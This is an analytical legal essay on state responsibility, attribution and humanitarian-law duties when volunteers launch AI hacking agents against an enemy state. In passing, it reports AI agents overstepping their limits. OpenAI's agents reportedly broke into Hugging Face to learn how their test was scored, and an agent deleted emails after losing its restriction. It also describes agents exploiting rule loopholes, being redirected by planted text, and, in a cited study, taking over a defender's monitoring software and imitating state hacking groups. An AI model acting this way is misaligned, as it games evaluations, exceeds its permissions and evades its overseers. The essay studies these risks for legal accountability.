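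The ministry's position changes if it knows agents are reading the channel. It might then publish targets as a data feed for software, with start times and a signal that withdraws a target. People do not need such a feed, so it would be good evidence that the ministry wanted agents to attack. If hundreds of agents followed the feed, the ministry would be choosing the victims and starting and stopping every attack, much as NoName057(16)'s administrators do. That would be stronger evidence of effective control than exists for most volunteer groups.

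### When the ministry supplies the agent or pays for its computing

If a ministry of State A gives volunteers a general hacking agent and lets them choose their targets, State A is not responsible for their attacks. As with American support for the contras, it would be responsible only for supplying the agent, which might itself be wrongful if the ministry was encouraging volunteers to use it on hospitals.

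An agent differs from a rifle because its supplier may already have made some of the decisions. Suppose the ministry distributes an agent that its staff have configured to find and disable hospital systems in State B, and a volunteer only has to start it. The staff are part of the state, and they chose the kind of target. A volunteer who runs the agent as supplied is carrying out the ministry's request, even if the ministry never stated it, and State A would find it hard to deny responsibility for the result. If she replaced the ministry's settings with a goal of her own, the ministry would have given her only a tool.

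Boutin argues that a state can also be responsible before anyone uses a system, if it fails to ensure that the system's design complies with the state's international obligations. She writes about systems that states develop or buy for military use, but the argument also applies to a ministry in State A that builds an agent for volunteers. State A would then be responsible for its own poor design, and State B would not have to show that the volunteer's attack was State A's act.

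An agent needs computing for as long as it runs, so a ministry that pays for the computing could stop the attack by cancelling the account, whereas it could not call back a rifle it had supplied. In the Nicaragua case, however, the International Court of Justice looked for control that the United States had "actually exercised", and heavy subsidies did not prove it. An unused power to cut off payments is therefore unlikely to be enough to make the state responsible. The payments would matter more if officials watched the agent's work and continued or withdrew the money depending on what it attacked.

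### When the agent attacks the hospital

Suppose the ministry asked only for an attack on the freight system, and the agent also disabled the hospital's bookings. When private people depart from a state's instructions, the International Law Commission suggested asking whether the unlawful act was "really incidental to the mission" or clearly outside it. A state that gives lawful instructions does not normally bear the risk that private people will carry them out unlawfully.

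The Commission uses "incidental" in two almost opposite senses. In this passage, an incidental act is part of carrying out the task, and the state is responsible for it. In its discussion of direction and control, the Commission says that a state is not responsible for conduct "only incidentally or peripherally associated" with an operation if the conduct also escaped the state's direction or control.

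Mačák gives an easy example of conduct beyond the mission. A state hires a company to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks, and the company's employees use their access to attack another state. The hospital is harder, and the answer may depend on how the agent came to attack it:

- The hospital and the freight company might use the same rented server, which the agent shut down. The loss of the bookings was then part of doing what the ministry asked, so it was incidental.
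- The agent might have broken into the hospital's network because it was connected to the freight company's. The break-in was a step in the task, but any damage to the bookings that this step did not require is harder to call incidental.
- The freight company's defences might have held, and the agent might have chosen the hospital as a substitute. That clearly went beyond the mission.

The Commission's test works better for people than for agents. People who abandon a mission often do so for private reasons, such as money or revenge, which makes the departure easy to recognise. Agents have no such reasons, and almost everything they do is in some way a means to their goal, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how their test would be scored. If every means to the goal counted as incidental to the mission, State A would be responsible for nearly any detour. A better test is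 whether a reasonable person who received the ministry's instruction would have understood it to allow the act. Under that test, the instruction would not cover the substitute attack on the hospital, even though the agent was still trying to disrupt State B's supplies.

An explicit order not to attack hospitals would help State A but might not be enough to avoid responsibility. The Commission proposed its test for acts that contravene both the instructions and the state's international obligations, so it evidently thought such acts could sometimes still be incidental. The general rule would also not protect State A if its instruction was itself unlawful. Ordering a volunteer to launch an agent that the ministry knows is likely to attack hospitals is hard to reconcile with IHL.

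If State A effectively controlled the whole operation, however, it is responsible even if the people involved ignored particular instructions. A ministry that supervises the agent's work and can halt it at any time is therefore more likely to be responsible than one that requests the launch and then does not supervise the agent. This is a bad incentive, because a ministry that supervises is more likely to save the hospital.

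### Why the rule for soldiers does not cover volunteers

If State A's military cyber unit had launched the same agent, State A would almost certainly be responsible for the hospital. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its organs do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The leading example is the *Caire* case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national and, when they failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. The commission that heard the case held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that their position gave them.

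If a soldier launches an agent as ordered and the agent departs from the plan, the soldier has not exceeded his authority. That does not help the state, because the launch was an official act. A state is responsible even for an officer who defies his orders, so it can hardly deny responsibility for the results of a launch it ordered.

The International Law Commission limited Article 7 to state organs, people who hold public powers, and organs lent by another state. The Commission asks whether officials were acting with apparent authority. A volunteer has no rank or public office, so she has no such authority to misuse. She is connected to State A only by its instruction or its control over the operation. If she goes clearly beyond the instruction and is not under that control, nothing connects her act to the state.

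This reasoning is consistent, but it has a drawback. In 1898 the Spanish government defended the rule for officials by arguing that there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. The same problem of proof arises with volunteers, and it is worse when their agents choose their own steps. A government that wants to use an unpredictable agent is legally safer if it asks a volunteer to launch it than if it assigns a soldier to do so.

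### Intent and foreseeability

If the attack is attributable to State A, the state cannot defend itself under the general law of responsibility by arguing that nobody meant to harm the hospital. The Commission wrote that only the act matters, "independently of any intention", unless the obligation breached requires a particular state of mind.

Some obligations depend on intent. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a protected group. Other obligations depend on knowledge or care. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody. The Articles on State Responsibility contain no presumption about whether fault is required, so lawyers have to look at each rule separately.

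A claim that State A deliberately targeted the hospital would depend on what the volunteer and the officials who instructed her intended, because the agent's selection of the hospital is not a human intention. If they all meant to attack only the freight system, State B would do better to rely on the duty to take precautions, where it could argue that someone launched the agent without adequate limits.

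Foreseeability could strengthen that argument. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that AI is pushing international law towards objective standards, because it is often impossible to reconstruct what anyone intended an opaque system to do. He distinguishes factual causation (the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct) from legal causation (the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). If a state deploys an AI system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, he would treat harm from the system's predictable behaviour as foreseeable.

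Marques applies this to manipulation as well. Hackers can change an AI system's behaviour by feeding it misleading data, and security specialists know these techniques well. He therefore does not think such interference normally breaks the chain of causation, although a highly sophisticated or unprecedented method might. On that view, if a state's agent attacked a hospital because somebody had planted false information, the state could not simply blame that person.

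Marques writes about states that deploy their own systems, and mainly about the ban on the use of force. He says that a state that chooses to deploy such a system assumes responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. This principle does not extend to volunteers, because of the Commission's general rule on lawful instructions. Foreseeability cannot replace the missing link between the ministry and the volunteer, but it can help to show that the ministry's instruction was itself careless or that a particular detour was a normal part of the task.

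How specifically someone must foresee the harm then matters. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports Kolt's doubt that a foreseeability limit suits AI agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable and hard to observe. He was discussing when an employer or other principal is liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising a human agent, but a similar difficulty arises in war. A ministry may have no way to foresee that an agent will enter a particular hospital by a particular route, but since the Hugging Face incident it can hardly claim to be surprised that an agent left its assigned target. It is better to ask whether the ministry could foresee that general kind of failure, because requiring it to foresee the exact harm would excuse those who use the least predictable systems.

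Kolt instead proposes basing private liability on each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. This would place more of the burden on the ministry than on the volunteer, who probably cannot test an agent thoroughly and could not compensate a hospital. The approach is attractive for liability between private parties, but the Articles on State Responsibility contain nothing like it.

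### Technical, operational and command attribution

Two papers from 2026 propose a framework for autonomous cyber operations that separates three findings: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, define these findings and stress that proving one does not establish another. They add a separate duty to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours after a state authorises such a system.

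Their fullest example is NotPetya, malware that spread far beyond Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. The table gives their definitions and their findings on NotPetya, then applies the definitions to the volunteer's agent.

| Finding | Definition | NotPetya | The volunteer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Forensic evidence shows that a system under the state's effective control carried out the operation | Established for Russia | The evidence leads to the volunteer's computer |
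| Operational | A documented authorisation record identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system | Undocumented | The volunteer configured it, and State A has no such record |
| Command | The commander who authorised it knew or should have known what kind of acts it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use | Undocumented | She has no commander |

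Malik and colleagues base the technical finding on the American indictment of six GRU officers. The malware reused a known password-stealing tool and disk-wiping code from the hackers' earlier operations, and some of its infrastructure overlapped with that of a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. None of these clues would be enough alone, but together they point to the same culprit. Malik and colleagues found no public record of who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine.

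NotPetya illustrates why the three findings should be kept separate, but it also shows a weakness in the framework. If GRU officers launched it in their official capacity, Russia was responsible under Article 4, regardless of who signed the order or whether anyone wrote it down. Malik and colleagues base their own argument on Article 4, so requiring a documented record would demand more proof than the law they rely on. It would also help a government that keeps no records.

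The command finding relies on a different area of law, Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which concerns the criminal responsibility of individual commanders. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges refused, in the *Blaškić* case, to convict a superior merely because he should have known of a risk, but they point out that the Rome Statute uses broader wording for military commanders. What a commander should have known matters at his trial, but a state's responsibility does not generally depend on anyone's guilt.

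The framework does not fit volunteers well, as the table suggests. It was designed for systems that states field through their own organs, and Malik and colleagues say that Article 8 governs non-state actors but do not work out how their framework would apply to them. It includes no finding that an official instructed a private person, which is what State B most needs to prove against State A. A version for volunteers could keep separate findings on which agent carried out the attack, who launched the agent, and whether a state instructed or controlled that person. The last finding would depend on Article 8 instead of the rules on military commanders.

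Keeping the findings separate would still be useful in such a case, because forensic evidence from the volunteer's laptop might not show whether the ministry ever wrote to her. Chen and colleagues make the related point that only legal attribution can establish a wrongful act, however strong the technical or political case.

Nayak and colleagues also draft a treaty rule under which a state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for harm the system causes within the limits of that authorisation, even if no human helped choose the individual target. The state could avoid responsibility by showing that the system scored highly enough on a measure of human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

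The draft would settle one of the disputes about volunteers. It does not expressly require the operator to be an official, so if the ministry's request counted as an authorisation, State A could no longer argue that the agent's acts were nobody's conduct. But the draft would give the hospital little help, because it covers only harm caused within the authorised limits. Read alone, it would even be narrower than current law for soldiers, since it would not cover a military agent that strayed into the hospital.

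A rule designed for volunteers would have to make a state responsible when an agent that it asked a private person to launch goes beyond its instructions. Governments would then gain no legal advantage by giving the least predictable agents to civilians. Such a rule would be new law, and the governments that benefit most from volunteers would have the most reason to oppose it.

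## Proving who was behind an operation

The tests for state responsibility apply to facts that are already established. In practice State B would first have to find out whose agent disabled the hospital's bookings, who launched it and what State A's ministry had asked her to do. How much of this it must prove depends on how it wants to respond.

### Technical, political and legal attribution

The Dutch government distinguished three kinds of attribution in a 2019 letter to its parliament, which NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) reproduces in *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*. Technical attribution is an investigation into who may have carried out an operation and how certain that is. Political attribution is a policy decision to link an operation to someone, publicly or not, without necessarily attaching legal consequences. Legal attribution is a victim state's decision to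 treat an act as another state's, in order to hold that state responsible for breaking international law.

Technical, political and legal attribution can each happen without the others. State B's analysts might trace the agent to the volunteer's laptop while knowing nothing about the ministry. Its foreign minister might blame State A on television, relying on intelligence reports and the political context. Neither the trace nor the accusation makes the attack legally State A's act.

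| Response | What State B needs |
|---|---|
| Publicly blaming State A | A political decision |
| Retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats | A political decision |
| Freezing the volunteer's assets or banning her from entry | Whatever State B's own sanctions law requires |
| Prosecuting the volunteer | Proof of her guilt in a criminal court, but no link to State A |
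| Countermeasures against State A | A breach of international law that is legally attributable to State A |

Countermeasures are acts, such as shutting down a network in the responsible state, that would normally break international law but are permitted in response to another state's earlier breach. The injured state must first invoke the other's responsibility and normally give notice. Its measures must be temporary and proportionate, and they may not involve force. State B would gain little from countermeasures because it is already at war with State A. They matter more to countries outside a war, such as the European states whose websites NoName057(16) attacks.

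### How much proof is enough

International courts have no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues describe four, from the strictest to the loosest:

- beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require;
- clear and convincing evidence, which makes a claim highly probable;
- preponderance of evidence, which only has to outweigh the evidence on the other side;
- prima facie evidence, which is enough unless the other side rebuts it.

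In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was exceptionally grave. That is close to the criminal standard. An accusation that a state ordered an attack on a hospital would be less grave than one of genocide, but a court would probably still require more than a narrow balance of probabilities.

Governments that act without a court describe the standard of proof loosely. Germany refers to a "sufficient level of confidence" and the Czech Republic to a "sufficient degree of certainty". Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, while Brazil insists that the difficulty of tracing cyber operations does not justify a lower standard. The Dutch government thinks the burden varies with the seriousness of the breach and of the planned response. Chen and colleagues report that most scholars favour a sliding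 scale of this kind.

A paper by Jeremy Davis, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?*, argues that states should need stronger proof for more severe responses. According to the paper, existing law does not work this way. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country has acted unlawfully even if its mistake was reasonable, but a reasonable mistake is allowed when a state uses military force in self-defence.

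He has found a real oddity, but he overstates it by saying that the rule on countermeasures amounts to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. The rule penalises mistakes but does not require a set amount of evidence. If State B acted on thin evidence and turned out to be right, its response would be lawful in the view of the European scholars who wrote with Chen. The rule therefore gives cautious governments a strong reason to wait for better evidence but does little to restrain reckless ones.

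### Why servers prove little

A server's location is often one of the easier facts to establish, but in 2015 a United Nations group of government experts warned that location alone may not be enough to attribute an operation to the state where the server stands. The volunteer could rent a server in State C under a false name, or send her agent's traffic through other people's computers without their knowledge. NoName's attacks come from its volunteers' own devices, so traffic from a flat in Madrid is not evidence against the Spanish government. Even if the server is in State A, its location does not show who used it.

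Chen and colleagues find no rule in current law that requires the state where an operation originated to prove that it was not responsible. Some writers favor such a rule because that state has better access to the facts, but it would let anyone frame a government by renting a server in its country.

Better evidence, such as the ministry's messages, is likely to be on State A's computers, and State B might have to break into them to get it. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice condemned Britain for gathering evidence unlawfully but relied on the evidence anyway. The Chinese and European scholars disagree about what the ruling means for governments acting outside court. The Chinese team thinks a state should not base a public accusation on unlawfully obtained evidence, or treat a response based on it as lawful. The European team would hold the state responsible for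 the intrusion but let the accusation stand if it is correct. The European view is more workable, because a government could otherwise hide its orders to volunteers by keeping them on its own network.

### Three gaps behind a denial

State A's denial could rest on any of three gaps in State B's evidence. State B may not know who launched the agent. It may know that the volunteer did, but have no evidence that she ever dealt with the ministry. Or it may have evidence only of dealings, such as praise or money, that fall short of the legal test. *Cyber attribution* (Tsagourias and Farrell, 2018) describes attribution as seeking an operation's mastermind more than the person who carried it out, but an operation by volunteers may not have a mastermind.

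AI agents widen the gap about the operator most. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, list eight kinds of evidence that investigators combine:

- technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures;
- the attackers' methods;
- similarities in their code;
- the political context;
- clues from language and working hours;
- informants;
- public sources, such as social media;
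- the attackers' mistakes.

An agent can work around the clock, write in any language and produce new code for each victim. If an agent had produced NoName's target lists, they might not have arrived during Moscow's working day. A volunteer who works with agents instead of colleagues also has fewer people who might reveal what she did. But agents don't hide the political context, and their operators still make mistakes.

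AI agents can make a volunteer's link to the state both harder and easier to prove. A volunteer who can do a team's work with an agent needs less money, training and software from a government, so investigators have fewer dealings to find. However, the ministry must still tell her what it wants. If she copies its request into the agent's instructions, or has the agent follow the ministry's channel, the agent's records may preserve evidence of the link that State A denies.

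When State B can prove some dealings, but not enough to meet the legal test, more evidence about the agent may not help. An agent still gives State A an extra argument, because a ministry that set only a broad goal can say it never asked for the attack that followed.

The WhisperGate attack shows how difficult it was to identify attackers even without AI agents. On 13 January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers attacked Ukrainian government services with destructive malware and, posing as Polish hackers, defaced government websites with messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish. The security firm ESET attributed the malware to Sandworm, with varying degrees of confidence, and CrowdStrike thought it resembled Sandworm's NotPetya. In September 2024 American prosecutors unsealed charges against five officers of a different GRU unit, 29155, and a young Russian civilian,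 Amin Stigal. The following year the investigative outlet The Insider, which had obtained logs from an unprotected GRU server, reported that Stigal's father had done the work.

The firms disagreed about the unit but agreed that the GRU was behind the attack. Which unit it was does not affect Russia's responsibility, because both are part of the state. A mistake about a volunteer would matter far more, because if State B identified the wrong person, evidence of that person's contacts with the ministry would not show who ordered the attack.

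### AI agents that imitate known hacking groups

Security firms often recognise a hacking group by its habits. They call a skilled and persistent group, usually one with ties to a state, an advanced persistent threat (APT). MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes profiles of the techniques each group uses. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could imitate five of these groups and whether the traces the agents left could be told apart.

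The groups were APT28 and Sandworm (both part of Russia's GRU), APT29 (from Russia's foreign intelligence service), the Chinese group APT41 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. For each group, the researchers turned MITRE's profile into instructions for an attacking agent. All the attackers ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in the researchers' own agent framework, CSI. They worked in two simulated settings, a company network of about 20 machines and a military exercise of about 15 machines that modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency. An AI defender had a 30-minute head start in every run. The researchers tested each group in each setting against each of two defending models, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each.

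The attackers broke into the company network in all ten runs and took over between 2 and 12 machines. In the military setting, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, mainly because barriers between parts of the network confined the attackers. Neither the group they imitated nor the defending model changed who won.

All 20 runs began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. Differences appeared only later, and only in the company network, because the attackers got further there. For example, the imitation of APT28 reused stolen password data to move between machines, and the imitation of APT41 intercepted logins. In eight of the ten company runs, the attackers also took over the defender's monitoring software and gave commands through it, a technique that none of the five profiles described.

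The researchers then checked what share of the techniques in the company runs appeared in the profile of the group being imitated. It was 80 per cent for APT29, 71 for APT28, 64 for APT41, 60 for Sandworm and 55 for Lazarus. They conclude that the imitations could plausibly pass for the real groups, so individuals can now look like a state's hackers and anyone with access to a suitable model can run a false-flag operation.

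The percentages do not support such a strong conclusion. Groups share many techniques, and the researchers also counted techniques associated with software each group is known to use, which made a match easier. A 64 per cent match with APT41 would be convincing only if the same run matched the other groups much less. Elsewhere the paper says the agents' behaviour was too generic to resemble any assigned group closely, which fits the identical openings better.

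The agents also left out much of what real groups do. None got in by sending deceptive emails, wrote custom malware, encrypted its communications or tried to destroy evidence. An experienced analyst might notice these omissions, but the study included no blind test of whether analysts could identify the groups. It compared only methods, one of the eight kinds of evidence.

The agents may also have behaved alike because they all used the same attacking model and framework, as Balassone and colleagues acknowledge. In a preliminary test on a separately developed framework, imitations of APT28 and APT29 matched their profiles within the same 55 to 80 per cent range. The researchers have not yet repeated the test for the other three groups. Claude also drafted the reports on what each agent had done, and a person then checked them against the logs. Alias Robotics, which built CSI, supplies its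 own security model to governments, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, although the researchers declare no competing interests.

The study therefore gives good reason to distrust an identification based on methods alone, especially from the early stages of an attack. A volunteer in State A, a criminal and a foreign intelligence service could all leave similar traces if they used the same agent. The study is weaker evidence that an agent could still frame the GRU after investigators had examined the code, the servers and the choice of victim. But even without a convincing imitation, a government can now answer a well-founded accusation by suggesting that somebody's agent was imitating its hackers.

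### Traces and records

Automated attacks are often easy to notice. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that agents running without restrictions leave a noisy trail, which for now makes them easier to detect. In the *Synthetic APTs* runs, defenders mostly noticed the scanning and password guessing, in as little as eight minutes. But in at least three runs, the defender never noticed the attacker.

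Detecting an attack is easier than learning who launched it. Google detected the fully automated campaign against French websites, but its main clue to who was responsible was the Russian comments in the code. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) describes these as a sign that a Russian speaker may have developed the tool, operated it or both. The code's author left instructions for a user, so someone else may have launched the system. Comments are also easy to fake, as the Polish messages in the WhisperGate attack show.

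AI can also help identify who was behind an operation, but only as far as its information allows. Adamov and Carlsson gave the traces of WhisperGate to eight statistical classifiers, and five rated Sandworm more likely than the unit that prosecutors later charged. ChatGPT also chose Sandworm at first. Its answers pointed more strongly to the right unit after the researchers gave it additional training or intelligence, which suggests that the extra information mattered more than the analysis.

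The most useful new evidence may come from AI companies. When an agent uses a model on a company's servers, every instruction passes through those servers, and the company can store it with the customer's account and payment details. Anthropic uncovered the Chinese espionage campaign and the group in Changsha this way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both Google's Gemini models and its investigations of break-ins. Google's November report describes a contractor that was using Gemini to help build a platform for running more than 100,000 social media accounts. Investigators with only the victims' logs would have struggled to learn that. SecurityBrief reports that Google also disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts.

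The volunteer's instructions to her agent could be more useful to State B than any trace on the hospital's network. They could show whether she named the hospital, set any limits or passed on a request from the ministry. A hacker who works by hand seldom writes down her goal, so instructions to an agent can be better evidence of intent.

An account identifies a customer, but that customer may have given a false name or, like the victims of the French-speaking hacker, had their access keys stolen. The company decides which of its records to publish, and State B may have no legal way to make a foreign company release the rest.

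If the volunteer downloads a model and runs it on her own computer, no AI company receives her instructions. Any record of them stays on her machine, and State B would have to seize or break into it before she deleted the record. The system behind the French campaign used both local models and outside providers, so no single provider could have seen all of its work. Google found it because the attackers had left a server containing the victims' data open to the internet. A careless operator can expose a local system this way, but State B could not count on such a mistake.

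### Denials that few people believe

A denial can be useful even if it is unconvincing. A government can expel diplomats on suspicion alone, but countermeasures based on a mistake are unlawful, so a denial that creates some doubt makes them risky. A joint response is harder still, because every ally has to be persuaded. *Hand and Glove* (Bund, 2025), a study of how authoritarian states use non-state hackers, finds that the practice complicates attribution and obstructs coordinated international responses. An ally that wants to avoid a confrontation can cite the doubt as its reason. The victim may also prefer to pretend to accept the denial, because openly rejecting it would create pressure to retaliate.

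Secrecy also helps the accused, because an accusation without evidence is easy to dismiss and outsiders cannot check it. Governments have good reasons to protect their sources, and none of the states that have published their views on international law in cyberspace accepts a legal duty to publish the evidence behind an accusation. Canada's position, which CCDCOE also reproduces, expressly rejects such a duty. Russia, however, has said that states should not make accusations without technical evidence, and Germany acknowledges that explaining an accusation can make it more widely accepted.

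Governments have named the sponsors of volunteer groups without going to an international court. Denmark did so for NoName in a public statement, and the United States did so for NoName and CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn in indictments. These announcements warn the public, and the accompanying charges and sanctions can make it harder for the people named to travel or use banks. But Security Delta's *Trends in Security Information* notes that such indictments and political statements refer only in a very limited way to the international rules that were broken.

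Prosecutors must prove what the defendant did, but they may never have to prove who was behind it, as in the Syrian case. A government that names a sponsor in an indictment is therefore making a political attribution in a legal document, and it can do so while leaving open whether the volunteers' attacks were the other state's acts.

Bund recommends developing responses that do not depend on political attribution. For example, European police were able to disrupt NoName's servers and warn its supporters without first proving that Russia was behind the group.

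## Duties of the operator and of states that gave no orders

Even if State B never proves that State A's ministry asked for the attack on the hospital, it can hold the volunteer to the rules that bound her when she launched her agent. It can also ask what State A and other states did to prevent or punish a breach, because their duty to do so applies even if nobody gave her orders.

### Why the rules bind a volunteer

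The Geneva Conventions address most of their rules to states and parties to a conflict, but they also oblige states to punish grave breaches and suppress other violations, whoever commits them. Rodenhäuser argues that civilians are therefore expected to obey international humanitarian law. A few provisions mention civilians explicitly, such as the duty of the civilian population to respect the wounded and sick. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals also tried people for acts committed before the tribunals existed. If the rules had not already bound those people, the judges would have punished conduct that was not a crime when it happened.

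The Rwanda tribunal held that a person can commit a war crime without having a special relationship with a party to the conflict, but a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought some rules might require one. Marco Sassòli, a scholar of international humanitarian law, thinks it is unclear whether a rule binds private people if breaking it is not a war crime.

That doubt matters more for people who launch AI agents than for hackers who work by hand. Leaving an agent unattended makes it harder to meet the duties to check a target and limit the damage, and an operator can breach many of these duties without committing a war crime. But it would be odd to release a volunteer from them. She is the only person in the operation, so if she doesn't have to take precautions, nobody does. Sixty-one states support the Montreux Document, which says that the staff of private military companies must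 obey IHL whatever their status, and the same reasoning applies to a volunteer.

### The eight rules for civilian hackers

The ICRC published its rules for civilian hackers in October 2023. Each rule restates existing treaty or customary law in plain language, although the press described them as the first rules of engagement for hackers. The list covers only some of the existing law, and some of its rules apply only to operations that count as "attacks" in IHL's technical sense. The table paraphrases the rules and adds Rodenhäuser's view of their scope.

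| Rule | Does it cover operations milder than an attack? | Does he list a breach as a possible war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not direct cyber attacks at civilian objects | No | Yes |
| 2. Do not use tools that spread automatically and do indiscriminate damage | No | Yes |
| 3. When planning an attack on a military objective, do everything feasible to spare civilians | No | In some circumstances |
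| 4. Do not conduct any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Do not attack objects that the population needs to survive or that can release dangerous forces | In part | Yes |
| 6. Do not threaten violence to terrorise civilians | Yes | No |
| 7. Do not incite others to break IHL | Yes | No |
| 8. Obey these rules even if the enemy does not | Yes | Yes |

An agent that only copied the freight company's timetables would break none of the rules, because IHL does not forbid gathering information. Disrupting a hospital's bookings falls under rule 4, however mild the effect. An operator who deliberately sent her agent to the hospital clearly broke that rule. If she never mentioned the hospital, the question is whether she took enough care to keep the agent away from it.

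### Which cyber operations are attacks

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Governments widely agree that this includes cyber operations likely to kill, injure or cause physical damage. They disagree, as the *Tallinn Manual* experts did, about operations that only stop a system from working. Denmark, Israel and Peru look for physical damage or effects comparable to those of conventional weapons. The ICRC counts any operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack. France counts an operation that leaves a system unable to provide its service, even temporarily, if the enemy must act to restore it. Costa Rica regards locking data with ransomware as an attack, even though the victim may get the data back.

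The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), by two Dutch officers, Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, shows why it matters whether a cyber operation counts as an attack. In its example, two allied states release the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds its own targets, disables military systems and has severe knock-on effects on civilians. One state calls this an attack, so it must apply the rules on verifying targets, proportionality and precautions. The other does not call it an attack and considers itself free of those rules. Pouw and Pijpers warn that the disagreement encourages states to design operations that fall just short of an attack.

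A volunteer who lets her agent choose the method does not know at launch whether the operation will count as an attack. Few governments would call it an attack if the agent flooded the freight system with traffic for an hour, but many more would if it wiped the system's servers. She cannot later say that she planned the milder operation if she never limited the agent to it. An operator should therefore follow the rules on attacks unless she has confined her agent to methods that clearly fall short of an attack.

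Operations that fall short of an attack are also subject to limits. Parties to a conflict must take constant care to spare civilians, and Additional Protocol I requires them to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under the principle of military necessity, the legitimate aim is to weaken the enemy's forces, not its population. Rodenhäuser finds it hard to reconcile these principles with any cyber operation directed against civilian objects, so flooding a bank's website with traffic may be unlawful even if it is not an attack. The case for applying these duties to the volunteer is weaker, because the treaty addresses them to the parties.

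### What an operator must check, restrict and be able to stop

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose methods that minimise harm to civilians. They must not attack if they expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it breaks these rules. The article is about human planners, so the volunteer still has these duties when the agent makes the choices. If she plans to leave the agent unattended, she has to carry out most of them beforehand.

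She first needs to know what the target is. For the freight system, that means finding out whether it carries the army's supplies and who else depends on it. Pouw and Pijpers point out that servers and addresses have no visible connection to the people who use them, and that soldiers and civilians often use the same equipment. A civilian at home has few ways to find out, and a post on the ministry's channel is only some evidence. If she is still in doubt, she may not go ahead, because Additional Protocol I then presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not making an effective contribution to military action.

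Proportionality is harder for the volunteer to judge than for a commander. Suppose the freight system also schedules deliveries of insulin. A general who knows that an offensive begins tomorrow might justify a day's disruption. The volunteer does not know about the offensive, so she cannot estimate the military advantage to weigh against the risk that patients may fall ill. She can safely proceed only if she expects very little harm to civilians.

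How much the operator can check depends on how precisely she instructs the agent. If she names a server, she can investigate it before the launch. If she tells the agent only to disrupt State B's military supplies, the broadest of Saito and colleagues' five levels, she has no specific target to investigate. She would then need good reason to believe that the agent can tell army suppliers from other companies as reliably as a careful person, or she would have to review each new target herself before approving it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, few private operators could show that their agents are that reliable.

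The restrictions also have to work. The agent that deleted emails in February 2026 had been told not to act, but it lost that restriction while condensing its own records. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, gives two further reasons for caution. Training that rewards success at a task produces agents that will use any route that works, including loopholes in their rules. An agent may also treat text on a web page or in a document as an instruction, so a stranger could redirect the volunteer's agent by planting a message where it will look. An instruction to avoid hospitals is therefore a weak precaution, and a barrier outside the agent's control that lets it reach only the freight company's network is much better.

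On a literal reading, the duty to cancel an attack arises only when a reason to cancel "becomes apparent" to the operator, so a volunteer who starts the agent and goes to work benefits from not looking. The duty of constant care closes this gap because it lasts throughout the operation. She should check on the agent often enough to catch a mistake before it does serious harm, have a way to stop the agent that does not depend on it following her instructions, and set a time at which it stops automatically. An unattended launch is defensible only against a military system so isolated that there is no realistic prospect of harm to civilians.

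IHL requires only what is feasible, but an amateur volunteer who finds these duties unrealistic can always decide not to launch, because they are under no orders. They have much more choice than a soldier whose unit is under fire.

### Tools that spread by themselves

Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, attacks using a weapon that cannot be directed at one, and attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC's second rule applies this ban to malware. It prohibits programs that spread automatically only if they also damage military and civilian objects without distinction.

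Stuxnet infected computers around the world, but its developers designed it to sabotage only a particular industrial set-up and to stop spreading in June 2012. NotPetya, by contrast, destroyed data on the machines it reached. IHL did not govern Stuxnet if there was no armed conflict at the time, but the comparison shows that malware that spreads widely is much easier to defend under the rule if its damage is confined to the military target.

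An AI agent that copies itself onto other computers can be harder to confine than a worm, because a worm follows the same rules on every computer while an agent may change its behavior depending on what it finds. An operator who cannot predict what the copies will do can hardly claim to have limited their effects. If the agent can cause damage, launching it with no limit on where it may go or how long it may run would probably be indiscriminate.

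An agent can break the same rule without copying itself. The system behind the attacks on French websites that Google reported in November 2026 may have attacked whatever software it could break into. A volunteer who did this in State B would not have directed her attack at a military objective, even if some of the victims turned out to be army depots.

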